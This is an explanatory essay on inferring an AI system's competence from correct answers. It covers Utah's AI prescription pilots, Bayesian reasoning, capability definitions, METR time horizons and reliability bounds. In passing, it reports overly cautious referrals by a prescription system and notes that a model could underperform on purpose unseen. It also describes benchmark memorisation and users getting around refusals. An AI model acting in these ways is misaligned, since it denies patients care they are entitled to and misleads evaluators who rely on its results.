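# When repeated correct answers justify trusting an AI system's competence

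## Correct answers as evidence of a hidden skill

Schools have always had to infer what students can do from a limited number of test answers, and education researchers have developed theory about when this inference is sound. People who deploy AI systems now face the same problem. They see a system get some tasks right and have to decide whether it can do tasks of that kind in general, including the ones nobody will check.

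Suppose an AI system handles requests to renew prescriptions. It asks each patient about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. A doctor checks the first ten decisions before anything goes to the pharmacy, and agrees with all ten. The doctor has other work to do. Should the eleventh request go through unchecked?

Utah has faced a decision of this form since January 2026. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company Doctronic runs a chatbot there that renews prescriptions, under a state scheme that lets officials waive laws for companies trying out new AI products. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the timetable for trusting the system. For the first 250 patients,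 licensed physicians review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

That timetable lists the rate of agreement between physician and AI as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did set one for a second company, Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines. Physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, so Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the scheme also included pilots by Nolla and August AI by October 2026.

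Programmers make a similar decision less formally. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can wait for its user to approve each action or carry on by itself. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that experienced users drift towards automatic approval, though they also interrupt more often when something looks unusual. These users have no set threshold like 250 and stop checking when it feels safe.

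### What the tester sees

The doctor in the example has to infer the system's skill from its answers, because nobody can observe the skill directly. The simplest model assumes that the test taker, here the AI system, either has the skill or lacks it. Testers call this hidden state mastery. Real skills come in degrees, and other models place the test taker on a continuous scale, but the all-or-none model is enough to show how the reasoning works.

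An item is one question or task that a tester marks right or wrong. Here, each item is a request to renew a prescription. Marking is easy in arithmetic, but in medicine the answer key is another doctor's opinion. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians, who work for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. If approval by either physician counts as agreement, the figure rises to 97%. The score therefore depends on who marks the answers, and both scores would fall short of the threshold the state set for Legion.

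Testers also have to decide what counts as a mistake. The system sent the other 28% of cases to a human, and physicians thought nearly a third of those referrals were overly cautious. A tester who cares only about harm to patients might accept the overly cautious referrals, but one who wants to know whether the system can tell a safe renewal from a risky one would mark them wrong.

Even with perfect marking, a test taker without the skill sometimes answers correctly. The probability of this is called the guess probability, after students who pick options on a multiple-choice test. The name is a little misleading for an AI system, because the probability has to cover every correct answer given without the skill, whether through luck, a memorised item, or a shortcut that happens to work on the test items. For example, a program that approves every request needs no medical knowledge to be right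 about every patient who is doing well on a familiar drug.

A test taker who has the skill can also answer wrongly, and the chance of this is called the slip probability. Doctronic's patients submit a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label, and a system that understands drug interactions could still misread a blurred dose and get the case wrong. People slip most often when a skill is new. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, who built some of the first tutoring software, assumed that knowledge gains strength with practice and that a student whose knowledge is still weak may slip even after learning the skill properly.

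### Two ways to decide wrongly

Answers may not reflect a test taker's skill, so whoever judges competence can make two kinds of error. False certification means declaring a test taker competent who lacks the skill, and missed competence means withholding that declaration from one who has it.

Both errors worry people in Utah. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board fear false certification. They wrote to ask for a halt to Doctronic's programme, citing the danger of automatically renewing medicines that can have side effects or interact with other drugs, as Perrone reported. The case for the programme rests on the harm from the opposite error. In the proposal attached to its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic pointed out that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. If the system can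 do the work, each month of full checking takes up doctors' time that patients elsewhere in the state are waiting for.

With a fixed set of answers, a tester can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Raising the pass mark keeps out more systems that lack the skill, but it also rejects more systems that have the skill and made a few mistakes. To reduce both errors at once, the tester needs more items, or items that better separate skilled from unskilled test takers. Where to set the pass mark depends on how serious each error is. People have to judge that by considering the effects on patients and doctors' time, because a statistical model can't determine it.

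### Bayes' rule in odds form

There is an exact rule for how far an answer should move the doctor's opinion. It is simplest in terms of odds: the probability that the system has the skill divided by the probability that it lacks it. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then reads:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed answer is if the skill is present than if it is absent. It depends on the guess and slip probabilities.

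Suppose the doctor starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the system has the skill, and that a correct answer is three times as probable from a system with the skill as from one without it. After one correct answer, the odds are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. A second correct answer triples the odds again to 9 to 4, or about 69%. If every answer counts as much as the first, ten correct answers in a row bring the odds to 59,049 to 4, or nearly 15,000 to 1.

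On those numbers the doctor could stop checking, but they depend almost entirely on the likelihood ratio of three for each correct answer. Suppose the ten requests all came from patients who were doing well on a common blood pressure tablet. The program that approves everything would get all ten right, just as a competent system would. If that program is the alternative the doctor has in mind, the likelihood ratio is one, and the odds are still 1 to 4 after ten correct answers. The doctor would learn more from a single request that ought to be refused, because the program would approve it and a competent system would not.

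The repeated multiplication is also valid only if, once we know whether the system has the skill, one answer doesn't help us predict whether the next will be correct. Ten similar patients can easily break this condition, because a shortcut that works for the first will probably work for the other nine. The ten answers then provide less evidence than ten independent answers would, and perhaps little more than one.

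The old odds have to come from outside the test. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care video and phone consultations in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. A reader impressed by that study will start with higher odds than a sceptical member of the licensing board. Bayes' rule doesn't settle which of them starts in the right place, but if they accept the same likelihood ratio for an answer, that answer must multiply both their odds by the same factor. A long enough run of informative answers will therefore persuade the sceptic that the system is competent, or the enthusiast that it isn't.

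### Mastery learning

Teachers faced this problem long before there were AI systems to evaluate. In mastery learning, a student moves on to new material only after showing proficiency in the material it builds on. *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* (Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues) credits the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom with first setting out the principles in 1968. *Mastery Learning Heuristics and Their Hidden Models* (Doroudi, 2020) credits Bloom with popularizing the method and traces the idea to progressive schools of the early twentieth century.

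Mastery learning requires someone to decide, for each pupil and each topic, whether the pupil is ready to move on. An ordinary timetable lets a teacher avoid this decision, because the whole class moves to fractions on the same day, whether or not every pupil has finished with division. Mastery learning therefore needs a mastery criterion, a rule that turns a record of answers into a decision. That decision can be wrong in two ways. A pupil who advances too soon lacks what the next topic needs, while one who advances too late does exercises that no longer teach anything, which researchers call over-practice.

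A teacher with thirty pupils can hardly keep such a record for each of them on every topic, but software can. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a program from Carnegie Mellon University that taught students to write short pieces of code in languages such as Lisp. The tutor contained several hundred small rules for writing programs. It compared each step a student took with those rules, and for each rule it kept a running estimate of the probability that the student had learned it. After the student finished the required exercises in a section, the tutor set extra ones until the estimate for every rule in that section was at least 0.95. The usual reference for this estimation method, now called Bayesian knowledge tracing, is a longer paper, *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994).

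Software of this kind now makes the decision for many students. Doroudi lists Khan Academy, Duolingo, ASSISTments and ALEKS among the platforms that use mastery learning, each with thousands to millions of students a year. Some calculate a probability, while others use a rule of thumb, such as three correct answers in a row. The doctor with ten good renewals is tempted to adopt a similar rule.

The stakes are higher in medicine, though. A student whom the software promotes too early will struggle in the next section, where a teacher or the program can notice and send the student back. If a doctor stops checking too early, the first sign of the mistake may be a patient who has fallen ill. A threshold that works well enough for Lisp exercises may therefore be far too loose for prescriptions, even if it was calculated correctly.

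### Reliability and transfer

When people ask whether they can trust a system, they usually treat two questions as one. The first is how reliable the system is on tasks like those in the test. The second is whether its success will carry over to tasks that need the same skill but look different. Educational researchers call this carryover transfer.

Answers are fairly direct evidence of reliability. If the requests the doctor checked are a fair sample of next month's requests, the share the system decided correctly is a sensible estimate of the share it will decide correctly next month, however it reaches its decisions. For this purpose, a shortcut that works on 99% of such requests is as good as understanding.

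Transfer is harder to infer, because it depends on why the answers were correct. Corbett and Anderson saw this problem in their Lisp tutor, where beginners practise on simple lists before moving to nested ones, which are lists that contain other lists. A student can do the early exercises with an everyday notion of a list, without understanding nesting. The tutor would still record mastery, though the rules the student learned might fail in later sections. Corbett and Anderson wrote that they could track a student's ability to manipulate symbols in specific contexts but could not directly track the student's understanding of those manipulations. For the functions that gave students the most trouble, they assumed no carry-over, so the tutor treated three functions in three settings as nine separate things to learn.

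The two questions are already getting mixed in the Utah pilot. Doctronic supported its request to renew old prescriptions with a study of urgent-care consultations, which was evidence about diagnosing and treating new complaints. The company's plans raise the same difficulty. The system can renew about 190 drugs, and the company excluded all injectables for safety. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to lengthen the list once the system has proved safe and effective, and mentioned diabetes drugs as candidates. A good record with tablets is strong evidence about more tablets. It is good evidence about injectables only if the system's questions and checks are right for those drugs too, which a count of correct tablet renewals cannot show.

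The users can change as well as the drugs. About three months into the pilot, a status note in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no serious safety incidents, but it also reported that an outside team had deliberately attacked the system and found possible vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. These findings are compatible because the first comes from ordinary patients asking for their usual medicine and the second from people trying to make the system fail. More renewals for ordinary patients would provide little evidence of how the system handles attackers, so an official who wants to know that has to test it with people who try to make it fail.

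## What it means for an AI system to be competent

A doctor who stops checking an AI system's prescription renewals has decided that the system is competent. People use that word in at least four senses. They may mean that the system gets a high share of some set of tasks right, that it has a skill rather than lacking it, that it ranks high on a scale of ability, or that it would succeed if it tried. A system can be competent in one sense and incompetent in another, so a tester has to decide which kind of competence a test should certify.

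The simplest measure of competence is the success rate, the share of tasks in a stated set that the system gets right, for example 97% of the prescription renewal requests that Utah patients send in a month. The rate depends on the tasks as well as the system, so it can fall if patients with rarer drugs join the scheme, even though the system has not changed. It also does not show how the system reaches its answers.

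Jo and Wilson (2026) observe in *Position* that nearly all AI evaluations report an average of this kind. The reasoning comes from classical test theory, an early twentieth-century theory that treats a score as the test taker's true score plus random error that averages to zero. The average counts every item equally, so a system earns as much credit for approving a common blood pressure tablet as for catching a rare drug interaction.

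Saying that an AI system has mastered a skill is a claim about why its answers were right. This claim goes further than a success rate, because it predicts success on tasks outside the test that need the same skill. It is also easier to get wrong. For example, renewing prescriptions involves both checking doses and spotting drug interactions, and a system could do one without the other. In that case, the question of whether it has "the skill" has no single yes-or-no answer.

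Ability is a position on a continuous scale, which testers estimate with item response theory from answers to items of known difficulty. The estimate accounts for difficulty, so a system that gets 70% on a hard test can be rated above one that gets 90% on an easy test. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. If that is right, testers may be able to say which of two systems is more able, but not by how much.

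### What a system would do if it tried

The fourth sense concerns what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from the view they think most machine learning practitioners hold, that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least some conditions. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the settings that control how the model generates text.

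They object that reliable success can be a coincidence. They imagine a man called Kevin who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. Kevin may have seen all these vases before, with their labels, and remember them, or he may be sorting them by condition, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Either way, his record is no evidence that he can detect a forgery.

BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Researchers found in 2019 that three simple rules explained much of its success. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote items on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell.

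Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their analysis, a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds, across items, whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at doing the task. They call being directed at a task "trying", but their analysis doesn't depend on whether models really try. Philosophers have analysed human abilities in a similar way since the early twentieth century, by asking what a person would do if they tried.

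To find out whether a model is trying, a tester changes the question in ways that should change the answer and in ways that should not. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is still correct, but it will stay 57 when 23 becomes 24, so the model was not adding. A model can also pass this test and give a wrong answer, for example if it adds but fails to carry.

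The tester then collects outputs under several sets of conditions, throws away those that fail the test for trying, and counts the successes among the rest. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. Harding and Sharadin want the tester to fix the test for trying in advance, because otherwise a tester who believed in a model could dismiss every failure as a case of not trying.

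They themselves discuss a well-known objection. Suppose a developer trains a model so thoroughly that no prompt ever gets it to produce hate speech. It may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Chisholm and Lehrer raised the same difficulty about human abilities in the 1960s.

Harding and Sharadin repair the analysis by requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. They measure availability by the probability that the model produces text that counts as that action. This gives the right answer about hate speech, but the analysis was meant to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do, and the repair makes the first depend partly on the second. If a model would give dangerous instructions once in a million requests, the tester has to decide whether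 that is often enough to count as available. Retraining gives more practical evidence. If a small amount of further training brings a behaviour back, Harding and Sharadin count that as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

The test for trying has limits too. It cannot distinguish between two skills that produce the same outputs in all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the tester has no irrelevant change to make. Harding and Sharadin suggest that testers may have to examine the model's internal workings in these cases.

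### Hard cases

A system that only stores the correct answer to every item in a test would score 100%, and an ability estimate would put it at the top of the scale. But it would lack the skill being tested, and it would fail the test for trying because it would have no answer once the tester changed a dose in a question. This is an extreme version of a real problem. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

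A lookup table's lack of skill matters only when the job includes items that are missing from the table. An auctioneer could usefully employ Kevin to judge only vases that he has memorised, and Harding and Sharadin accept that he can detect forgeries in that setting. If he had memorised every Ming vase in existence, they would say that he can detect forgeries, without that restriction.

A system that can do a task but declines raises the opposite problem. Suppose it receives 100 renewal requests, refers 80 to a doctor, and decides the other 20, getting 19 right. Its success rate is 19% if a referral counts as a failure, and 95% on the requests it attempted. A clinic that wants to save doctors' time should look at the 19%. For a dangerous task, such as helping someone make a poison, the success rate among attempts matters more, because a determined user may find a way around the refusals.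 But that rate can overstate the system's ability, since it may have attempted only the easy requests. Harding and Sharadin are wary of capability claims that rest on a narrow range of attempts. Testers can see when a system openly refuses, but not when it gives a wrong answer on purpose.

Some systems succeed only when the prompt is worded in a particular way. Classical test theory handles this badly because, as Jo and Wilson note, it treats mistakes as random, whereas the mistakes of AI systems vary systematically with phrasing, settings and the earlier conversation. Adding questions to a typical benchmark does not average this effect away, because each question is phrased only one way and the same people write them all. Suppose a system gets 90% of requests right when they arrive as a tidy form and 60% when patients write in their own words. A test of 5,000 tidy forms will give an estimate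 of 90% with a small margin of error, but if half the patients write in their own words, the true rate is 75%.

Harding and Sharadin's analysis doesn't settle whether such a system has the capability. The wording of the prompt is one of the conditions, and success in a single set of conditions is enough for a capability. But an output counts as an attempt only if rewording the prompt would leave the answer unchanged. A tester can meet both requirements by making only small changes within the wording that works. The purpose of the test matters more than this technicality. A doctor needs a system that works with whatever patients write. Someone assessing a dangerous capability should worry if even one wording works, because attackers will look for it.

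Suppose a system handles ten difficult drug interactions correctly and gets ten simple dose conversions wrong. Its success rate is 50%, as it would be for a system with the opposite record. Item response theory assumes that a test taker who can do hard items will usually manage easier ones, so a tester relying on its ability estimate would expect too much of this system on doses and too little on interactions. The difficulty scale may be at fault if testers ranked the items by how hard people find them. Jo and Wilson consider it an open question what it means for a problem to be intrinsically difficult for an AI system. In this case, it makes sense to treat interactions and doses as two skills and certify them separately.

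### The same answers under different theories

Jo and Wilson argue that every evaluation assumes some theory of what capability is, and that evaluators should state theirs. To show that the choice of theory matters, they tested seven openly available language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight kinds of task, including finding rhymes, judging causes and recommending films. The questions came in several wordings. Jo and Wilson analysed the answers under four theories: classical test theory, item response theory, and two that divide competence into separate skills and rely on the researcher to specify which tasks need which skills. They also describe a fifth theory, which uses response times, but for most AI systems speed depends largely on hardware and network delays.

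Classical test theory and item response theory ranked the models in much the same order, but the same score could lead to different conclusions under each. One Qwen model was equally accurate on tasks about word categories and sarcasm, yet its ability estimate under item response theory was higher for word categories because those questions were harder.

The two skill theories conflicted more seriously. The models did badly at recommending films, and under one theory the only possible explanation was weak social reasoning. The other theory also included world knowledge as a skill, so Jo and Wilson could attribute many of the failures to that. The models' social reasoning scores were therefore markedly higher under the second theory, although their answers were the same.

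The answers did not show which map of skills was right, because Jo and Wilson had drawn both maps themselves. A tester who reports that a system "has social reasoning" may therefore be reporting an assumption. The experiment is weaker evidence about mastery as a yes-or-no state, since they let each skill vary continuously when they fitted these models. They advise analysing the same answers under several plausible theories and explaining any disagreement.

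Anyone who wants to extend a medical AI system to new drugs needs a theory of skills to identify which skill its past successes demonstrated. Some developers would reply that a benchmark is an engineering tool and only has to predict how well a system works in use. That is nearly right for a doctor who only wants to know how reliable the system is on familiar requests.

### How high a success rate to demand

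In all four senses, whether a system counts as competent depends on how often it has to succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes the reasoning of language models, defines capability by the probability that a model solves a given task. If the probability is practically zero, the model effectively cannot solve the task, and if it is above a chosen threshold, the model has the capability. In between, a correct answer may be a lucky guess. A model that solves a task 80% of the time has the capability at a threshold of 75% but not at 99%.

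METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure that shows how much the threshold matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people took. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports the task length at which it crosses 80%.

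When METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, the model could complete tasks of up to 2 hours 17 minutes with 50% success, but only 25 minutes with 80% success (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Someone who needs four successes in five should therefore expect GPT-5 to manage tasks less than a fifth as long as the 50% figure suggests.

Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore does not mean that GPT-5 had an even chance on every two-hour task. Repeated success on one of these tasks is good evidence that GPT-5 can do that task, but poor evidence that it can do others of similar length.

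Horizons have grown quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks to METR's set and reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities were improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. Horizons also depend on uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in these estimates as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change their rate of growth.

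A horizon is also specific to the kind of task that METR used. The November report included tasks that call for judgment, and the models were weaker on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons on METR's scale with horizons for research work inside two AI companies. Naam estimated the models' 80% horizons on METR's scale from their scores on a general index. These were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The ratios are rough because Naam extrapolated the METR-scale horizons. Still, it is credible that horizons are shorter for the companies' research work, since METR itself found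 that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

Utah's 99% standard for Legion's second stage is far above 80%. GPT-5's two published figures give a rough estimate of its time horizon at 99%. Its odds of success were 1 to 1 on tasks that take a person 137 minutes and 4 to 1 on tasks that take 25 minutes, so the odds quadrupled when tasks became about five and a half times shorter. If that pattern continued, the odds would reach 99 to 1 on tasks that take about half a minute.

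The pattern may well not continue. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, length makes almost no difference to how difficult they are for AI systems. To measure the 99% horizon directly, METR would need many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. On a 100-item test, a system that is right 99% of the time should make one mistake on average, so one error in the answer key would roughly double its apparent failure rate.

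## What an unbroken run of correct answers shows

A system that makes no mistakes in a test has a measured success rate of 100%, but it may still make mistakes later. Many systems that sometimes fail would have produced the same record for the doctor who agreed with all ten renewals. How often could a system fail and still plausibly produce ten correct answers?

### The lowest success rate that fits the run

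Suppose the system gets each request right with the same probability p, whatever happened on earlier requests. The chance of n correct answers in a row is then p^n. A system that is right half the time gets ten in a row about once in a thousand tries, so ten correct answers make a rate of 50% hard to believe. A system that is right 80% of the time gets ten in a row in 11% of tries, so the same run can't rule that rate out.

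By convention, statisticians rule out any success rate at which such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate that survives is the one for which p^n equals 0.05, so:

lower bound on the success rate = 0.05^(1/n)

Ten correct answers give a lower bound of 0.74. The doctor's evidence is compatible with a system that gets one request in four wrong.

| Correct answers, no errors (n) | Lower bound on success rate | Upper bound on error rate | 3 divided by n |
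|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 299 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| about 3,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The last column uses an approximation. When errors are rare, the chance of seeing none in n answers is close to e^(−n × error rate), which falls to 5% when n times the error rate is about 3. The highest plausible error rate is therefore about 3/n, so demonstrating an error rate ten times lower takes ten times as many correct answers.

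The "95% confidence" for these bounds means that a tester who uses the method on many systems will set the bound above the true success rate at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of having a true success rate above the bound, because that chance also depends on how good the system was expected to be before the test.

One error raises the number of answers a tester needs to demonstrate a 99% success rate from 299 to about 473. Utah's pass marks for Legion look weaker by the same calculation. If physicians disagree with the system on four of the first 250 requests, the most the state allows, the lower bound on its success rate is 96.4%, although the pass mark is 98%. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 give a lower bound of 98.4%. Even no disagreements in the first 250 would demonstrate only 98.8%.

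### Laplace's rule of succession

Under the rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance that the next answer is correct after n correct answers and no errors is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten correct renewals, this chance is 11/12, or 92%, which is higher than the lower bound of 74%.

Laplace assumed that every success rate p from 0 to 1 was equally probable before the test. After n correct answers in a row, the probability density at each p is proportional to p^n, and the mean of the distribution is (n+1)/(n+2).

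Laplace's rule is generous mostly because it takes an average. Under the same starting assumption, the system has a 95% chance of exceeding a success rate of 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is 76% after ten correct answers and close to the ordinary bound. Laplace's rule gives an error rate of about 1/n, while the bound gives 3/n. The average suits someone predicting the number of errors across many systems with perfect records, but the doctor has one system and would want to know how bad it could be.

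Laplace's assumption also justifies less confidence in a long run of future answers than in the next one. The chance that the next m answers are all correct is (n+1)/(n+m+1), so after ten good renewals the chance of another ten is 11/21, just over half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached nearly the same result for software that runs continuously. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is 50%.

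### Four premises

To get from a perfect record to trust in future answers, the doctor has to assume four things:

1. The system stays the same.
2. The answers are independent of one another.
3. The tested tasks are a fair sample of future tasks.
4. Nobody picked out this run afterwards because it was perfect.

If all four are true, the bound applies to next month's requests. With AI systems, each of them often fails.

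A developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and a clinic might need a special test to notice. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem in ordinary software, where a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes. The only way they saw to rule this out was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, by running each version five times on every task. On a set of professional tasks, Claude Opus 5 moved between passing, partial and failing scores on 22% of tasks, and its successor Opus 5.5 did so on 38%. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands into a computer, the newer version was steadier, with scores that varied on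 27% of tasks against 36% for the older one. These differences could be due to chance, since each comparison used at most 66 tasks, but they give a clinic no reason to assume that an old version's record applies to a new one.

A system can also become less reliable even when the model stays the same, because its surroundings change. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention databases that move and software interfaces that change format, and recommend retesting agents periodically.

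The simplest way to lose independence is to give a system the same item several times and count every answer. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) treats such answers as nested within items, because repeats mostly show how the system handles that one item. Sediqin and colleagues found that differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, and differences between runs of the same task for the other 22%. With that split, the standard formula for clustered samples implies that five runs on each of 20 tasks give about as much information as single runs on 24 tasks. If all 100 answers are correct, a tester who treats them as independent will report a lower bound of 97% on the system's accuracy, but the bound should be about 88%.

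Answers to different items can also be wrong for the same reason. This matters especially when a clinic uses one AI system to check another and hopes that they won't make the same mistakes. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much independent failure matters when three versions of a program vote on each output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs every second. The probability that a majority will be wrong is about one in 100 million per hour if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as one in 100 if they don't.

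Butler and Finelli also described an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini argued that this should be expected even when different teams write the versions separately, because some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. AI models trained on much the same text have even more in common than separately written programs do.

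Testers can do the calculation without assuming independence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add a second unknown, the chance that a program fails a test right after failing the previous one. But a perfect run contains no failures, so testers can't estimate this chance directly from it.

The tested tasks may also be unrepresentative, or the system may have memorised them. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

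Finally, someone may have chosen the run because it was good. If a company tries 20 versions of a system, each of which is right 80% of the time, there is a 90% chance that at least one will get ten out of ten. A buyer who hears only about that one will calculate a lower bound of 74%, as if it had been the only version tested. A tester who keeps going until a streak appears makes a similar mistake.

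AI agents vary enough between runs for this kind of selection to matter. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a set of software repair tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Reported improvements of two or three points may therefore be noise. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80 on one task, but the Qwen model could not repeat it.

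People can select favourable results without intending to mislead. On Terminal-Bench, Sediqin and colleagues counted each agent's first run on a task as its official result. Of 180 official passes, 68 were on tasks that the same agent failed at least once in five runs. Anyone who looks only at the passes is selecting lucky runs along with skilful ones. Choosing the number of tests and the pass mark in advance gives some protection, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that testers set minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

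### Very low failure rates

Even when all four premises are true, the test may be too long to carry out. Regulators commonly require that a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years, to demonstrate that rate.

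Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long testers would wait to see a rare failure. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

Engineers usually repair faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli checked whether a trend of improvement could replace some testing. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard for flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause errors most often show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. Littlewood and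 Strigini cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

One exception that could matter for AI is a system that rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that gets one input a month and handles it in a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing. A developer can likewise run a prescription system on thousands of invented patients overnight. But someone then has to decide whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli expected to take longer than producing the answers.

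Road safety poses the same problem with less extreme numbers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, starts from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars do no worse than this, a company would need them to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by the death rate. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars did sometimes kill people, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

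The same report found that a few million miles would be enough to test claims about injuries and crashes, because these are much more common. Physicians' disagreements with a prescription system are also common enough to count, and 3,000 reviewed renewals could show an error rate below one in 1,000. If the state wanted evidence that fewer than one renewal in a million kills a patient, physicians would have to follow three million patients without a death.

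### Prior evidence

These calculations leave out what the tester knew before the test. Someone with good reason to expect a reliable system needs fewer correct answers to be convinced, though Littlewood and Strigini showed how strong that reason has to be. In their example, a tester wants a system that has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. Even if the system completes the test without a failure, the tester can conclude that it is this reliable only if they more or less believed so beforehand.

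Strong prior beliefs can also bring in unchecked assumptions. Bayes' rule needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and people rarely have such detailed opinions. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns against inventing the missing details, because they strongly affect the conclusion when a test produces few or no failures.

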